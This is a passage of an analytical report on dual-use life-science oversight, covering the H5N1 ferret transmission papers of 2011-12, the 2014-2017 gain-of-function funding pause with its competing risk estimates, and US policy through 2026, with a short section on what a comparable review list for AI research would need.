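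### Weak points in the design

The Fink committee wanted to catch dangerous work before it began, but its main example, the mousepox study, shows how hard that is. By the committee's account, there was no obvious reason not to do the study. An alert reviewer might have asked questions, because earlier work had shown that the gene the team inserted made a related virus more virulent in mice. But the team expected a better contraceptive, and the effect on vaccinated mice surprised them. A system that reviews only proposals would probably have let the study through. The National Academies' *Policies Governing Dual-Use Research in the Life Sciences Are Fragmented* (2017) recognises this and favours stepping in either before the research or when an unusual finding turns up during it.

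Early review also depends on researchers recognising the danger, but in 2017 the academies found that most life scientists still knew little about biosecurity. Harris criticised the NSABB for letting researchers make the first assessment of their own projects, because they want the work to go ahead and seldom have security expertise.

The local committees were not well prepared either. A 2004 study by the Sunshine Project, a group that monitored biological weapons research, found that scores of biotechnology companies had no registered biosafety committee. Many existing committees either never met or approved projects wholesale. The National Research Council noted in 2007 that the Sunshine Project had not disclosed its criteria, but considered the committees' membership a deeper problem. The microbiologist David Relman told the council's meeting that the committees "can't do biosecurity"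 because nobody had taught their members how to think about misuse.

The Fink committee wanted its review to apply regardless of who funded the research, but the NIH guidelines it relied on bind only institutions that take NIH money for recombinant DNA research. A private laboratory with no federal money could ignore the system. The penalty for violating the guidelines is loss of funding, and Harris could not establish that NIH had ever imposed it. As of 2017, privately funded researchers and journal editors who wanted advice from government experts still had no established way to get it.

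Harris preferred a legally binding system in which governments would license scientists and laboratories, and independent reviewers would examine the most consequential projects before they started. Local bodies would handle most of these reviews, and an international authority would decide on the most dangerous projects. This would close the funding gap and end self-assessment, but many countries would have to give an outside body power over their laboratories. In 2017 the academies found no international organisation giving systematic attention even to guidance.

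By 2017 the federal version of the list missed concerns in newer fields such as synthetic biology and covered some research that needed no oversight. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015) concluded that the dual-use label had failed to clearly identify which research needs extra scrutiny.

### What a list for AI would need

A biologist who plans to alter a pathogen often knows which of its properties might change. AI developers are less able to predict what training will change. Training a model to write better software can also make it better at finding security flaws, and the developer has to test the model to learn how much better. A list of AI experiments of concern could include projects with a clearly dangerous aim, such as training a model to break encryption. But it would also have to include warning signs that appear during or after training,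 such as a sharp rise in a model's hacking ability, and specify which work must stop until someone has reviewed those signs.

The list would also need a baseline. Biologists can compare an altered virus with the original, but for AI the useful comparison is with what people can already do using existing tools, and that changes with every new release. One review would not be enough, because different elicitation methods can greatly change a result. Sharma and colleagues point out that AI models can produce new protein designs and genetic sequences that fall outside biology rules written around particular pathogens.

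AI research has fewer outside checks than biology. A university biologist usually has to satisfy a funder, a biosafety committee and a journal, but a company that pays for its own AI research may face none of these, and it can publish on its own website, as Anthropic did with the HAWK attack. A large training run does offer a natural point for early review, because it costs so much that someone senior has to approve it. But that person works for the company that wants the model, which is the same conflict of interest Harris saw in biologists assessing their own projects. Elicitation research may not have even this check, since researchers can often do it with an existing model.

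## Why were the H5N1 bird flu papers held back and then published?

The Fink committee's list of experiments that need review includes making a pathogen spread more easily and changing which hosts it can infect. By 2011 two laboratories with US government funding had done both with H5N1, a strain of bird flu, and had written papers explaining how. In December 2011 the government's advisory board, the NSABB, recommended publishing the papers without their key details, but it reversed that recommendation at the end of March 2012.

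### The ferret experiments

Scientists identified H5N1 in people in Asia in 1997. The virus rarely infects humans and hardly ever passes between them, but by 2012 about 60 percent of people with confirmed infections had died. Nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread through the air between mammals. If it could, governments had a reason to prepare vaccines, and laboratories testing samples from birds might learn which genetic changes to look for.

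Ron Fouchier, at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, each led a team that used NIH money to produce an altered bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. Each virus needed relatively few genetic changes, and the two teams found different sets. Neither team had designed its experiments to measure how deadly or contagious the new virus was, according to a WHO report reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

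Fouchier announced the result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before any journal had published it. The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* recounts that he told the audience someone had convinced him "to do something really, really stupid". *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". These remarks caught the attention of counter-terrorism officials in Europe and the United States. If the work posed an attention hazard, Fouchier created much of it himself before any censor was involved.

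Fouchier's paper went to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*. The journals and their reviewers recognised that the research could be misused, and the government asked the NSABB for advice.

### The advice to leave out the details

On December 20, 2011, NIH announced that the board had recommended publishing the general conclusion, that H5N1 could become transmissible among mammals, but leaving out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board also recommended that the authors explain the purpose of the work and their safety precautions. The US health department agreed and passed the advice on to the authors and editors, who were free to ignore it because the board had no legal authority over publication, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

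The board, which was unanimous, published its reasons on January 31, 2012. It feared that someone could use the details to build a virus that would cause a pandemic deadlier than the 1918 flu, and it called its advice unprecedented in the life sciences. In 2005 the same board had unanimously backed full publication of research that recreated the 1918 virus, according to Tu's *Between Publishing and Perishing*.

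The members thought publishing the basic result alone would bring most of the benefit with the least risk. This would work only if the missing details were hard to reconstruct and the health officials and scientists who needed them could get them another way.

### The pause and the WHO meeting

On January 20 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium. It covered experiments to make highly pathogenic bird flu spread more easily among mammals, and all work on the viruses that already did so in ferrets. Other H5N1 research continued. NIH and other US agencies also promised to observe the moratorium. The journals were still withholding the results of the earlier experiments.

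WHO gathered 22 people in Geneva on February 16 and 17, where they read the full and shortened versions of both papers under tight security. They concluded that publishing the shortened versions was "not viable" because public health agencies urgently needed the information, and they preferred full publication. But they wanted publication to wait until someone had explained the research to the public and reviewed its safety. They also extended the moratorium indefinitely and saw no purpose in destroying the altered viruses.

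WHO had a diplomatic reason to worry about secrecy. In 2011, after years of negotiation, its member states had agreed to share samples of dangerous flu viruses and the benefits of research on them. Both teams had received their samples through WHO's network. Countries with H5N1 outbreaks might stop sending samples if foreign laboratories used them and withheld the findings.

### Why the board changed its mind

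The NSABB met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised versions of both papers. Its members questioned the authors, heard a classified security briefing and saw unpublished data on how the virus was spreading. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further clarifications.

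The majority's main reason was that, after reading the revised papers, they believed neither team had made a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. In January the board had written that one of the altered viruses remained highly pathogenic. To the six dissenters, Fouchier's virus still appeared to be as pathogenic as the original strain, and they thought his paper would be immediately useful to someone planning harm. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because his team had used less virulent strains.

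Eighteen advisers disagreed with one another about this even after questioning the man who made the virus, surely in part because nobody had designed the experiments to answer the question.

The majority also cited new field data suggesting that knowledge of specific mutations could improve surveillance, though it admitted that this needed more research. It feared that other countries would see the United States as hiding useful health information. It still said Fouchier must not add anything that would enable someone to make a virus with both dangerous properties.

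NIH director Francis Collins accepted the advice in April. Collins (2012) noted in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that the Dutch government was still conducting its own review of Fouchier's work. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2 and *Science* published Fouchier's on June 22, according to a timeline from the National Academies.

The moratorium on experiments was meant to last 60 days but lasted about a year, until January 2013, according to *Gain-of-Function Debate* (van der Bruggen, 2015). For roughly seven months of that time, anyone could read how to do the experiments that the researchers who devised them had promised not to continue.

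### Would the details help more than they harmed?

Supporters of publication expected the details to help health agencies recognise a dangerous strain early. Fouchier said in a television interview that teams could then go to the outbreak area and try to eradicate the virus. If that failed, having already tested vaccines and drugs could still gain them months. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* reports that every mutation in Fouchier's virus already existed in some natural strain, though not all in the same one, so agencies had something to look for.

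Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, doubted that anyone would spot such a virus in time to stop it, or that the vaccines and drugs were good enough if they did. The dissenters added that the virus might evolve differently in nature, so watching for the published mutations could distract from more important ones. Two laboratories found two routes, so there are probably others, which gives this argument some support. But an incomplete list of warning signs can still be useful. The benefit of publishing the full papers was also smaller than supporters sometimes implied, because governments would have learned from even the shortened papers that H5N1 could become a pandemic virus.

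Opponents of publication feared that the papers would give terrorists instructions. *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017), a legal and ethical study of the case, cites a reply from the weapons researcher Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. She found that using such knowledge depends greatly on organisation and management, which a paper cannot pass on. Her finding is reassuring about amateurs, but much less so about trained virologists or government laboratories.

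Experts also disagreed about how dangerous the virus was. The virologist Peter Palese argued that the reported death rate of about 60 percent was too high because it counted only severe cases. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, NSABB member Michael Osterholm and a co-author replied that surveys of past infection supported a rate between 30 and 80 percent. Enemark observes that a milder virus would make publication less dangerous but also less valuable, because any pandemic to be prevented would be less severe.

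Fouchier and two colleagues argued that people with bad intentions did not need their paper, because others had already published methods for making similar viruses. The Geneva participants agreed that the methods were not new, and thought knowledgeable scientists could work out what the editors had removed. Many colleagues also already knew the results. Richard Ebright, a biologist who wanted all such research to stop, called controls on publication "utterly futile".

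Enemark replies that collecting scattered information and explaining it clearly takes time and skill, and that readers of a published paper don't have to do that work. The claim that the details were already easy to find also undermines the case for publication, since health agencies would then gain little from it. In fact the methods were public but the particular mutations were new, and those were what both a health agency and an attacker would want to know.

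Publishing the methods also created a risk of accidents, because less careful laboratories might repeat the experiments and let the virus escape. Fouchier insisted that scientific research had never triggered a virus pandemic. Enemark answers that laboratory infections, including some with the SARS virus, have gone undetected before. The NSABB treated accidents as a secondary concern in 2011, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, but accidents became central to the debate before the US government paused funding for some of this research in 2014.

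Officials could not add these considerations up because, as Enemark notes, they had no reliable data on how likely any of the outcomes were and no common unit for comparing public health with national security. Michael Imperiale, another NSABB member, wanted to put the burden of proof on the scientists who wished to publish. Enemark finds this too cautious, partly because a flu pandemic eventually ends and so does not do irreversible damage. That is a poor reason, since the deaths are irreversible.

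### Why nobody could share the details selectively

The NSABB always meant for some people to have the details. In December the US government said it was working on a secure way to give them to people with a legitimate need. The editors of both journals also insisted that responsible flu researchers get the full information. Bruce Alberts of *Science* later said that his journal's default was full publication because there was no way to get the information to those people.

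The Geneva participants discussed what such a mechanism would require. Someone would have to set criteria for access, run the system, send the material securely and make sure the recipients kept it confidential. The recipients would include laboratories and health officials in many countries with different laws. Tu expected hundreds of scientists to qualify. Classifying the papers would have kept them from most of the foreign officials who needed them.

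Tu also doubted that vetting would keep out the most dangerous people. A weapons programme hidden inside a national laboratory could claim a legitimate need. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI identified as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, could probably have done the same, since he had spent decades on anthrax research in US government laboratories.

Every form of managed access, including classification, is vulnerable to insiders, but a system that stops only some attackers may still be worth having. Lack of time was the bigger obstacle in 2012. The Geneva participants thought it impossible to set up a system quickly, but said that one might be needed in future. In March the NSABB voted for publication but urged the government to build a system without delay. It expected findings "in the very near future" that only selected people should see. The case is therefore strong evidence that managed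 access is hard to set up quickly, but much weaker evidence that it cannot work.

Enemark later proposed that governments license researchers to send a complete paper to a list of approved recipients. Each government would also share the findings with every country in the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons. This would reduce suspicion of secret weapons work, but it would also give the details to any member government running a secret weapons programme.

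### The Dutch export licence

In 2012 the Dutch government decided that Fouchier's paper also needed an export licence before it could go to an American journal. European Union rules require a licence to send certain dual-use technology outside the EU, and the list of controlled items includes highly pathogenic H5 viruses. No European government had applied these rules to a manuscript before. A scientist who deliberately broke them could face six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

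Fouchier first said he would publish without a licence, then applied for one under protest. The Dutch government granted it on April 27, after a closed meeting with scientists and security experts in The Hague. *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (Bleker, 2012), a very short letter to parliament from the state secretary responsible, mentions only the NSABB's favourable advice and the US government's decision to follow it. The ministry said in a separate statement that Bleker had also weighed academic freedom, health and safety.

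The medical centre went to court over whether Fouchier had needed a licence. The rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, and his lawyer claimed both exemptions. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem rejected both. It held that Fouchier had gone beyond known methods by identifying the necessary genetic changes, and that *Science*'s willingness to publish the paper showed that it was new. It also held that making an airborne virus was a practical goal, and that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic.

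The ruling on basic research is debatable, because Fouchier was trying to find out whether something could happen in nature. But he had not helped his case. Koos van der Bruggen, who worked on the Dutch code of conduct for biosecurity, told The Trench that Fouchier called the work fundamental in some settings and a search for vaccines or ways to prevent bird flu in others.

In mid-2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the Haarlem judgment on procedural grounds, because Fouchier had received his licence and had nothing left to sue over. The court did not decide whether he had needed one. In a written reply to a member of parliament, the health minister said that the ruling left the licensing system in place (Ziengs and Schippers, 2015, *Vragen van het lid Ziengs (VVD) aan de Minister van Volksgezondheid*). Van der Bruggen said that most people involved took the same view, and that a scientist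 who wanted a court to settle the matter would have to sue before applying for a licence.

The licence was also a clumsy tool. In a 2015 letter to the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*), two members of the government conceded that it was their only legal means of preventing publication and that it applied only at the end of a project. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences had proposed a standing committee to assess risky projects early. The government declined, preferring to rely on universities' safety officers and existing government offices.

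### Who took part in the decisions

NIH paid for both experiments and managed the board that reviewed them. Tu reports that a board member accused NIH of choosing speakers and briefings for the March meeting that favoured publication. NIH replied, in CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*, that it had planned the agenda carefully to get the most rigorous scientific review. Six members voted against Fouchier's paper, so approval was not automatic, but we don't know how the other 12 would have voted after hearing different speakers. Osterholm, one of the six, said that the board had "kicked the can down the road" on the larger policy questions.

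The Geneva meeting was more open to this criticism. Its 22 participants included Fouchier, Kawaoka and representatives of the US institute that had funded them, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). WHO had also asked the group to find practical solutions and leave the broader social questions aside. The two virologists knew more about the viruses than anyone else, so WHO had good reason to hear from them, but they did not need to be part of the group that reached the consensus on publishing their own papers. To its credit, WHO also invited representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating, whose people were most at risk from a natural outbreak. *The WHO Meeting on Controversial H5N1 Research*, an analysis written soon afterwards, predicted that the next stages would be far more political, because governments would have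 to settle who takes part and how to reach decisions.

The approvals were not independent. The NSABB reconvened after new data came out in Geneva, the US government followed the NSABB, and the Dutch state secretary cited both. An early mistake could easily have carried through to the later decisions.

Some American politicians objected to the whole process. Jim Sensenbrenner, vice chairman of the House science committee, called the administration's handling of the papers "ad hoc, delayed, and inadequate". The president's science adviser, John Holdren, answered that the board had never before advised against publishing information from a paper, so the government had not needed a system for restricting such information. This is a weak excuse because the Fink committee had foreseen such papers eight years earlier.

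### After publication

No one is publicly known to have used either paper to make a weapon. This is weak evidence that publication was safe, because a secret weapons programme would not reveal its sources and biological attacks are rare anyway. The Dutch health minister told parliament in 2015 that such an attack was not very likely, partly because an effective weapon is complex to make.

The benefits of publication are also hard to establish. H5N1 began spreading among US dairy cattle in 2024, which made it more urgent to know how the virus adapts to mammals. The best evidence for publication would be an outbreak in which health officials acted sooner because they recognised a mutation from the 2012 papers. In the debate over the cattle outbreaks, people have argued for this kind of research, but their arguments are not evidence that these two papers helped.

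*Pandemic risk stemming from the bovine H5N1 outbreak* makes one such argument, that scientists cannot understand pandemic risk by studying only existing viruses and must also study those that could easily evolve from them. It blames cautious regulation, and public hostility to virology since COVID-19, for discouraging this work. If that is right, the same restrictions may have kept scientists from testing the dissenters' claim that mutations selected in a laboratory are a poor guide to what H5N1 will do in nature.

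## What did pausing gain-of-function research achieve?

The H5N1 dispute was about publishing experiments that two laboratories had already done. In October 2014 the US government took up the question of whether anyone should do such experiments at all. It stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as easier spread. This was relinquishment, at least for a time, and the funder imposed it, whereas flu researchers had declared their own moratorium in 2012.

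### The 2014 funding pause

The pause followed a series of safety incidents at government laboratories. On October 17 the U.S. Government (2014) announced that it would release no new money for projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily spread among them through the air. (SARS and MERS are severe diseases caused by coronaviruses.) Scientists could still study natural strains. Agency heads could exempt projects they found urgently necessary for public health or national security.

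The pause was partly voluntary. According to official answers published in November (U.S. Government, 2014), officials had stopped affected work funded by contracts but had only asked scientists who already held grants to stop. The pause did not cover computer modelling or experiments on isolated genes. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*, the announcement surprised many researchers and left many unsure how to proceed.

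NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause, and the count later rose to 21. Science Trends' *U.S. Has Lifted A 3-Year Long Ban On Creating Deadly Viruses* reports that NIH eventually let ten continue, while eight influenza projects and three MERS projects stayed on hold. So nearly half of the projects went ahead before the pause ended.

Officials had planned to spend six months deliberating and three writing a policy. The pause instead lasted three years and two months, until December 19, 2017.

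### Two estimates of the danger

Two public health researchers who supported the pause tried to put a number on the risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, considered work on a flu virus that is both deadly and easily spread, and multiplied three quantities:

expected deaths per laboratory-year = chance of a laboratory infection × chance that the infection starts a pandemic × deaths in the pandemic

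They estimated the infection rate from reports by US laboratories registered to handle dangerous pathogens, which had recorded four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or roughly 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. For the chance that an infection starts a pandemic, they took a range of 5 to 60 percent from published models of how an infected worker might spread flu. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance that a laboratory starts a pandemic in a given year.

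Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population, then about 7 billion. If the virus killed between 1 and 60 percent of the people it infected, the toll would be somewhere between 17 million and 1.6 billion. (The article prints 2 million and 1.4 billion. The 2 million looks like a slip, since the article's own inputs give 17 million and its final answer needs the larger number.)

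Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory does this work. Almost every year nobody would die, but the rare exception would kill so many people that the average is still very high. A second set of records, from a federal institute's own laboratories, showed three infections in 634,500 hours of work and gave an even higher estimate of 10,000 to over 10 million deaths per full-time worker per year.

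In January 2015 Fouchier's *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* objected that the estimate was based on average laboratories and ignored the precautions at his own in Rotterdam. His staff worked through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets, in pairs when they handled animals. They were vaccinated against H5N1, took antiviral drugs after any possible exposure, and had to go into quarantine. He gave each precaution a number and multiplied the numbers together.

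| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year in US records | 0.2% | below 0.014% | 14 times |
| Better containment and training | no adjustment | cuts risk to a tenth | 10 times |
| Vaccine and drugs prevent infection | no adjustment | cut risk to 7% | 14 times |
| Treated worker gives off less virus | no adjustment | cuts spread to a hundredth | 100 times |
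| Quarantine | no adjustment | cuts spread to a hundredth | 100 times |
| Virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | no adjustment | halves spread | 2 times |

Together, these differences make Fouchier's risk estimate about 40 million times lower. He concluded that an infection would spread beyond the worker less than once in 33 billion years. He also thought the assumed death tolls were unrealistic, but even with them, his probabilities imply at most about 0.05 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

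Both sides used the same records for the first row. None of the four infections involved a virus, so Fouchier treated the rate for viruses as less than one infection in the whole period. He also counted by person instead of by laboratory, and only ten people had access to his laboratory. *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape* (2015) compares the results for infection alone, which are one in a million per laboratory-year for Fouchier and two in a thousand from the US records, a factor of 2,000. The remaining factor of 20,000 comes from what Fouchier assumed would happen after a worker caught the virus.

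Three of Fouchier's adjustments, the factor of ten for containment and the two factors of a hundred, are round numbers with little or no measurement behind them. He acknowledged that nobody had exact figures for how well individual safety measures work, and said he was assuming the factor of ten. Without those three adjustments, the gap shrinks from 40 million to about 400.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, examined each adjustment. Many of the workers in the US records had already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so subtracting those benefits again counts them twice. They thought, based on clinical data, that drugs and vaccination would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not a hundred times. They also pointed to three recent incidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in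 which staff moved dangerous material out of secure laboratories because they believed it was harmless. Airtight cabinets in those laboratories could not protect people in the laboratories that received the material.

The lack of viral infections is also weaker evidence than it seems. With no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the usual statistical rule gives a highest plausible rate of 3 divided by 2,044, or about 0.15 percent a year, which is close to the figure Fouchier was trying to replace.

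The biggest problem with Fouchier's calculation is that it multiplies the effects of the safeguards as if each would fail independently. Quarantine and antiviral drugs both depend on someone noticing the exposure. If staff miss one infection in ten, quarantine cannot cut the spread by more than a factor of ten, and the drugs don't help in the cases they miss either.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate also has weaknesses, several of which they listed themselves. Most of this work takes place in laboratories with more protection than the standard biosafety level 3. A virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people, and one that did might kill fewer than 1 percent of those infected. The top of their range applies only if a virus spreads as easily as pandemic flu and is as deadly as H5N1. Fouchier also noted that natural flu pandemics occur about every 30 years, and even on his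 critics' figures, such a pandemic is at least 30 times likelier in any year than one from a particular laboratory. But the laboratory risk adds to the natural one, and people can choose not to take it.

Fouchier's estimate of 33 billion years is not believable, because no human institution is that reliable. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is a reasonable warning, but it is little help in estimating the risk at one unusually careful laboratory. The true figure for Rotterdam probably lay somewhere between the two estimates, which are very far apart.

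### What the Gryphon study found

The government wanted an independent study of the risks and benefits, so NIH hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific. Over eight months, the firm compared altered viruses with natural ones to find which changes add to the danger. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) summarised the results for the NSABB.

Most of the changes Gryphon examined added less risk than critics feared. A flu virus that spread as well as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5 percent of its victims would pose a greater pandemic risk than any known natural strain. Every other combination of traits that Gryphon examined posed less risk than the 1918 flu. For bird flu, the only change that raised the risk was easier spread among people, because natural strains spread too poorly to cause a pandemic. That finding partly supports Fouchier's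 critics, though Gryphon also said that nobody can convert easier spread among ferrets into a rate of spread in human cities.

Gryphon gave theft and sabotage as much weight as accidents. A thief who secretly infected a member of the public would be much more likely to start an outbreak than an infected laboratory worker, because laboratories monitor their workers' health and can isolate them. Gryphon estimated that one such event every 50 to 200 years would pose as much risk as all accidents combined.

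The study also considered the danger from published information. It found little information left to protect for influenza, since the methods were already in print, but significant remaining risk for coronaviruses. Stopping flu experiments in 2014 could still prevent accidents, but it came too late to keep most of the knowledge from spreading.

Scientists need animals that show human-like coronavirus disease to test treatments, and Gryphon found gain-of-function methods critical for developing them. Safer methods could also answer some other questions about coronaviruses. This supports judging projects one at a time, since a ban on the whole category would stop some work that has no good substitute.

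The client had also asked how likely an accident was in absolute terms, but Gryphon could not say. Ritterson and Casagrande explain why in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017). Most of the risk came from human error. In one scenario, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. But they found only one source of error rates measured in biological workplaces, a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota, and took the other rates from aerospace and nuclear power. The United States also had no comprehensive record of laboratory accidents, and apparently no count of its high-containment laboratories.

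So the official study could not settle the argument between Fouchier and his critics. Ritterson and Casagrande recall that, without absolute numbers, the policy debate kept returning to how much risk was acceptable. They proposed a national system for reporting accidents and near misses, modelled on the one US aviation set up after a 1974 crash. Another airline had narrowly avoided the same accident weeks earlier but had warned only its own pilots. The NSABB also recommended such a system, but the White House guidance of January 2017 did not adopt it. This was the pause's most obvious missed opportunity, since Ritterson and Casagrande estimated that $5 million a year would have made a real start.

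### From the 2017 framework to the 2025 order

An NSABB working group used Gryphon's results in a draft report, NSABB (2016). In December 2017, the US health department issued a review framework, and NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* ended the pause the same day. Under the framework, a panel in the health department would weigh the risks and benefits of the most dangerous proposals before NIH could fund them.

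*The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) reports that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. As with the journals' screening, the low number may partly reflect how the system worked, because the agencies that wanted to fund the research decided which proposals to refer. Britschgi also says that NIH funded gain-of-function work on SARS-like viruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology during the pause, and that the panel never saw it. Whether that work met the official definitions is disputed, which suggests how much depended on the definitions and on who applied them.

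In May 2024 the White House published a new policy that combined the rules for dual-use research of concern with those for enhanced pandemic pathogens. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, and universities had prepared for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) reports that on May 5 President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The order also called for ending federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern and suspending such research in the United States until the new rules were ready.

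NIH stopped accepting new applications for this research two days later, and in July it suspended funding for 40 experiments. Critics of gain-of-function research were among those who objected to the list, which included work on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public and almost nothing in virology. The biologist Richard Ebright told Britschgi that NIH's virology staff had failed to report the dangerous projects they oversaw. Ebright has campaigned against such research for years and could not see inside NIH, so his claim is an unconfirmed accusation. Whatever the cause, the ban was aimed at engineered pandemic viruses but mostly stopped other research, so it did not work as intended.

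The deadline for the new policy passed on September 2, 2025. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who advised NIH on the drafts until August, said the arguments were about how much the public would see and whether officials could bypass the process on national security grounds.

### The 2026 policy

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on July 28, nearly eleven months late. It lists seven outcomes. Five largely overlap with the Fink committee's list: greater harm, weaker immunity or vaccine protection, resistance to treatment or detection, greater stability or easier spread, and a change in the hosts or tissues the agent infects. The other two are making people, animals or plants more susceptible to an agent, and recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

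Federal agencies may not fund research that aims for, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of these outcomes if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The earlier rules for dual-use research relied on a list of pathogens, whereas this policy covers research on any biological agent, based on the possible consequences.

If a project might produce one of the outcomes but the risk is less clear, it goes to a single independent review body for the whole government, whose members must have no conflicts of interest. The body must make sure that the project isn't the prohibited kind of research, and it should normally finish within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. It only makes a recommendation, and the funding agency makes the final decision.

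Researchers still assess their own projects first, which was Harris's complaint about the NSABB's plan in 2007. The new policy gives them more reason to be honest. They must state in writing whether their work meets the definitions, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. An institution that breaks the rules can immediately lose its current federal funding and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years.

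The policy also deals with surprises like the mousepox result. If a project unexpectedly starts to look like prohibited research, the lead scientist must stop and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Failing to recognise the danger can also bring penalties. This may backfire, because a scientist who could lose five years of funding over an honest misjudgement has a reason to avoid the field, or to avoid looking too closely for danger. Ritterson and Casagrande found that laboratories were already reluctant to share information about accidents, and the aviation system they admired collects reports without assigning fault.

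The policy places few requirements on publication. Authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks, and journals "should consider" setting up review procedures. This is odd, because the policy counts an information hazard among the harmful consequences that can make research too dangerous to fund. But it is consistent with putting the main control before the experiment, because an effective ban would leave little to withhold.

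Scientists disagree about the result. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) says that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will cause confusion. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the main American society for microbiologists warned that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, and one of its officers argued for spending on safer facilities and training instead. The wording is loose enough that, because much ordinary virology changes which cells a virus infects, which research is banned depends almost entirely on how reviewers interpret "significant negative societal consequences".

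Those readings were not yet available when the policy appeared. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave agencies 120 days to publish guidance and kept projects already flagged under the 2025 order on hold until NIH had its own requirements in place.

### What the pauses changed

The clearest effect was delay. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led the other H5N1 study, said in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that his team would now propose experiments it could not do during the pause. A handful of flu and MERS studies remained delayed even after December 2017 because officials had not yet decided what to do with them, according to UW–Madison's *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies*.

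Whether that delay made anyone safer depends on disputed estimates of the risk. By Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, stopping a single laboratory from doing this work for three years would have avoided between 6,000 and 4 million expected deaths. By Fouchier's, it would have avoided practically none. Most of the paused projects were probably less dangerous than work on the virus Lipsitch and Inglesby considered, so the real benefit was likely towards the lower end of their range or below it.

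The pause also held back potentially useful research, including projects aimed at better seasonal flu vaccines. The three MERS projects that stayed on hold were in the field where Gryphon found some gain-of-function methods hardest to replace. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered the general complaint about lost benefits by arguing that money withheld from one experiment can pay for another, which may also lead to discoveries nobody foresaw. This is a good answer, but it works only if funders move the money, and it is less persuasive when no safer experiment can answer the question.

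There is less evidence that work moved elsewhere. The Wuhan research is the usual example, but according to Britschgi it was already under way with American money, so it shows a gap in enforcement more than it shows researchers moving to avoid the rules. Relabelling is easier to see. When funding depends on whether an experiment is "gain-of-function" or "dangerous", both the scientists and their funders have a reason to decide that it isn't, and the 2025 suspensions suggest that these labels can be a poor guide to the actual risk.

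The rules improved slowly. In 2014 there was no standing federal review for all such experiments, and by 2026 there was a design for one with audits, penalties and a duty to stop when something unexpected happens. But the first version took three years and reviewed a handful of projects, officials replaced the second before it took effect, and the third arrived almost twelve years after the pause began. Much of the basic data on laboratory accidents needed to judge whether any of these rules work was still missing when Gryphon finished. A draft biosafety policy from NIH (2026) would help by widening the range of research whose accidents institutions must report.

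### Research that takes no public money

All of these measures work mainly by attaching conditions to federal money. The Congressional Research Service found no overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties. The main exception covers the possession, use and transfer of certain listed pathogens and toxins. According to the first footnote of the 2026 policy, stopping dangerous gain-of-function research at all US institutions would take a new law.

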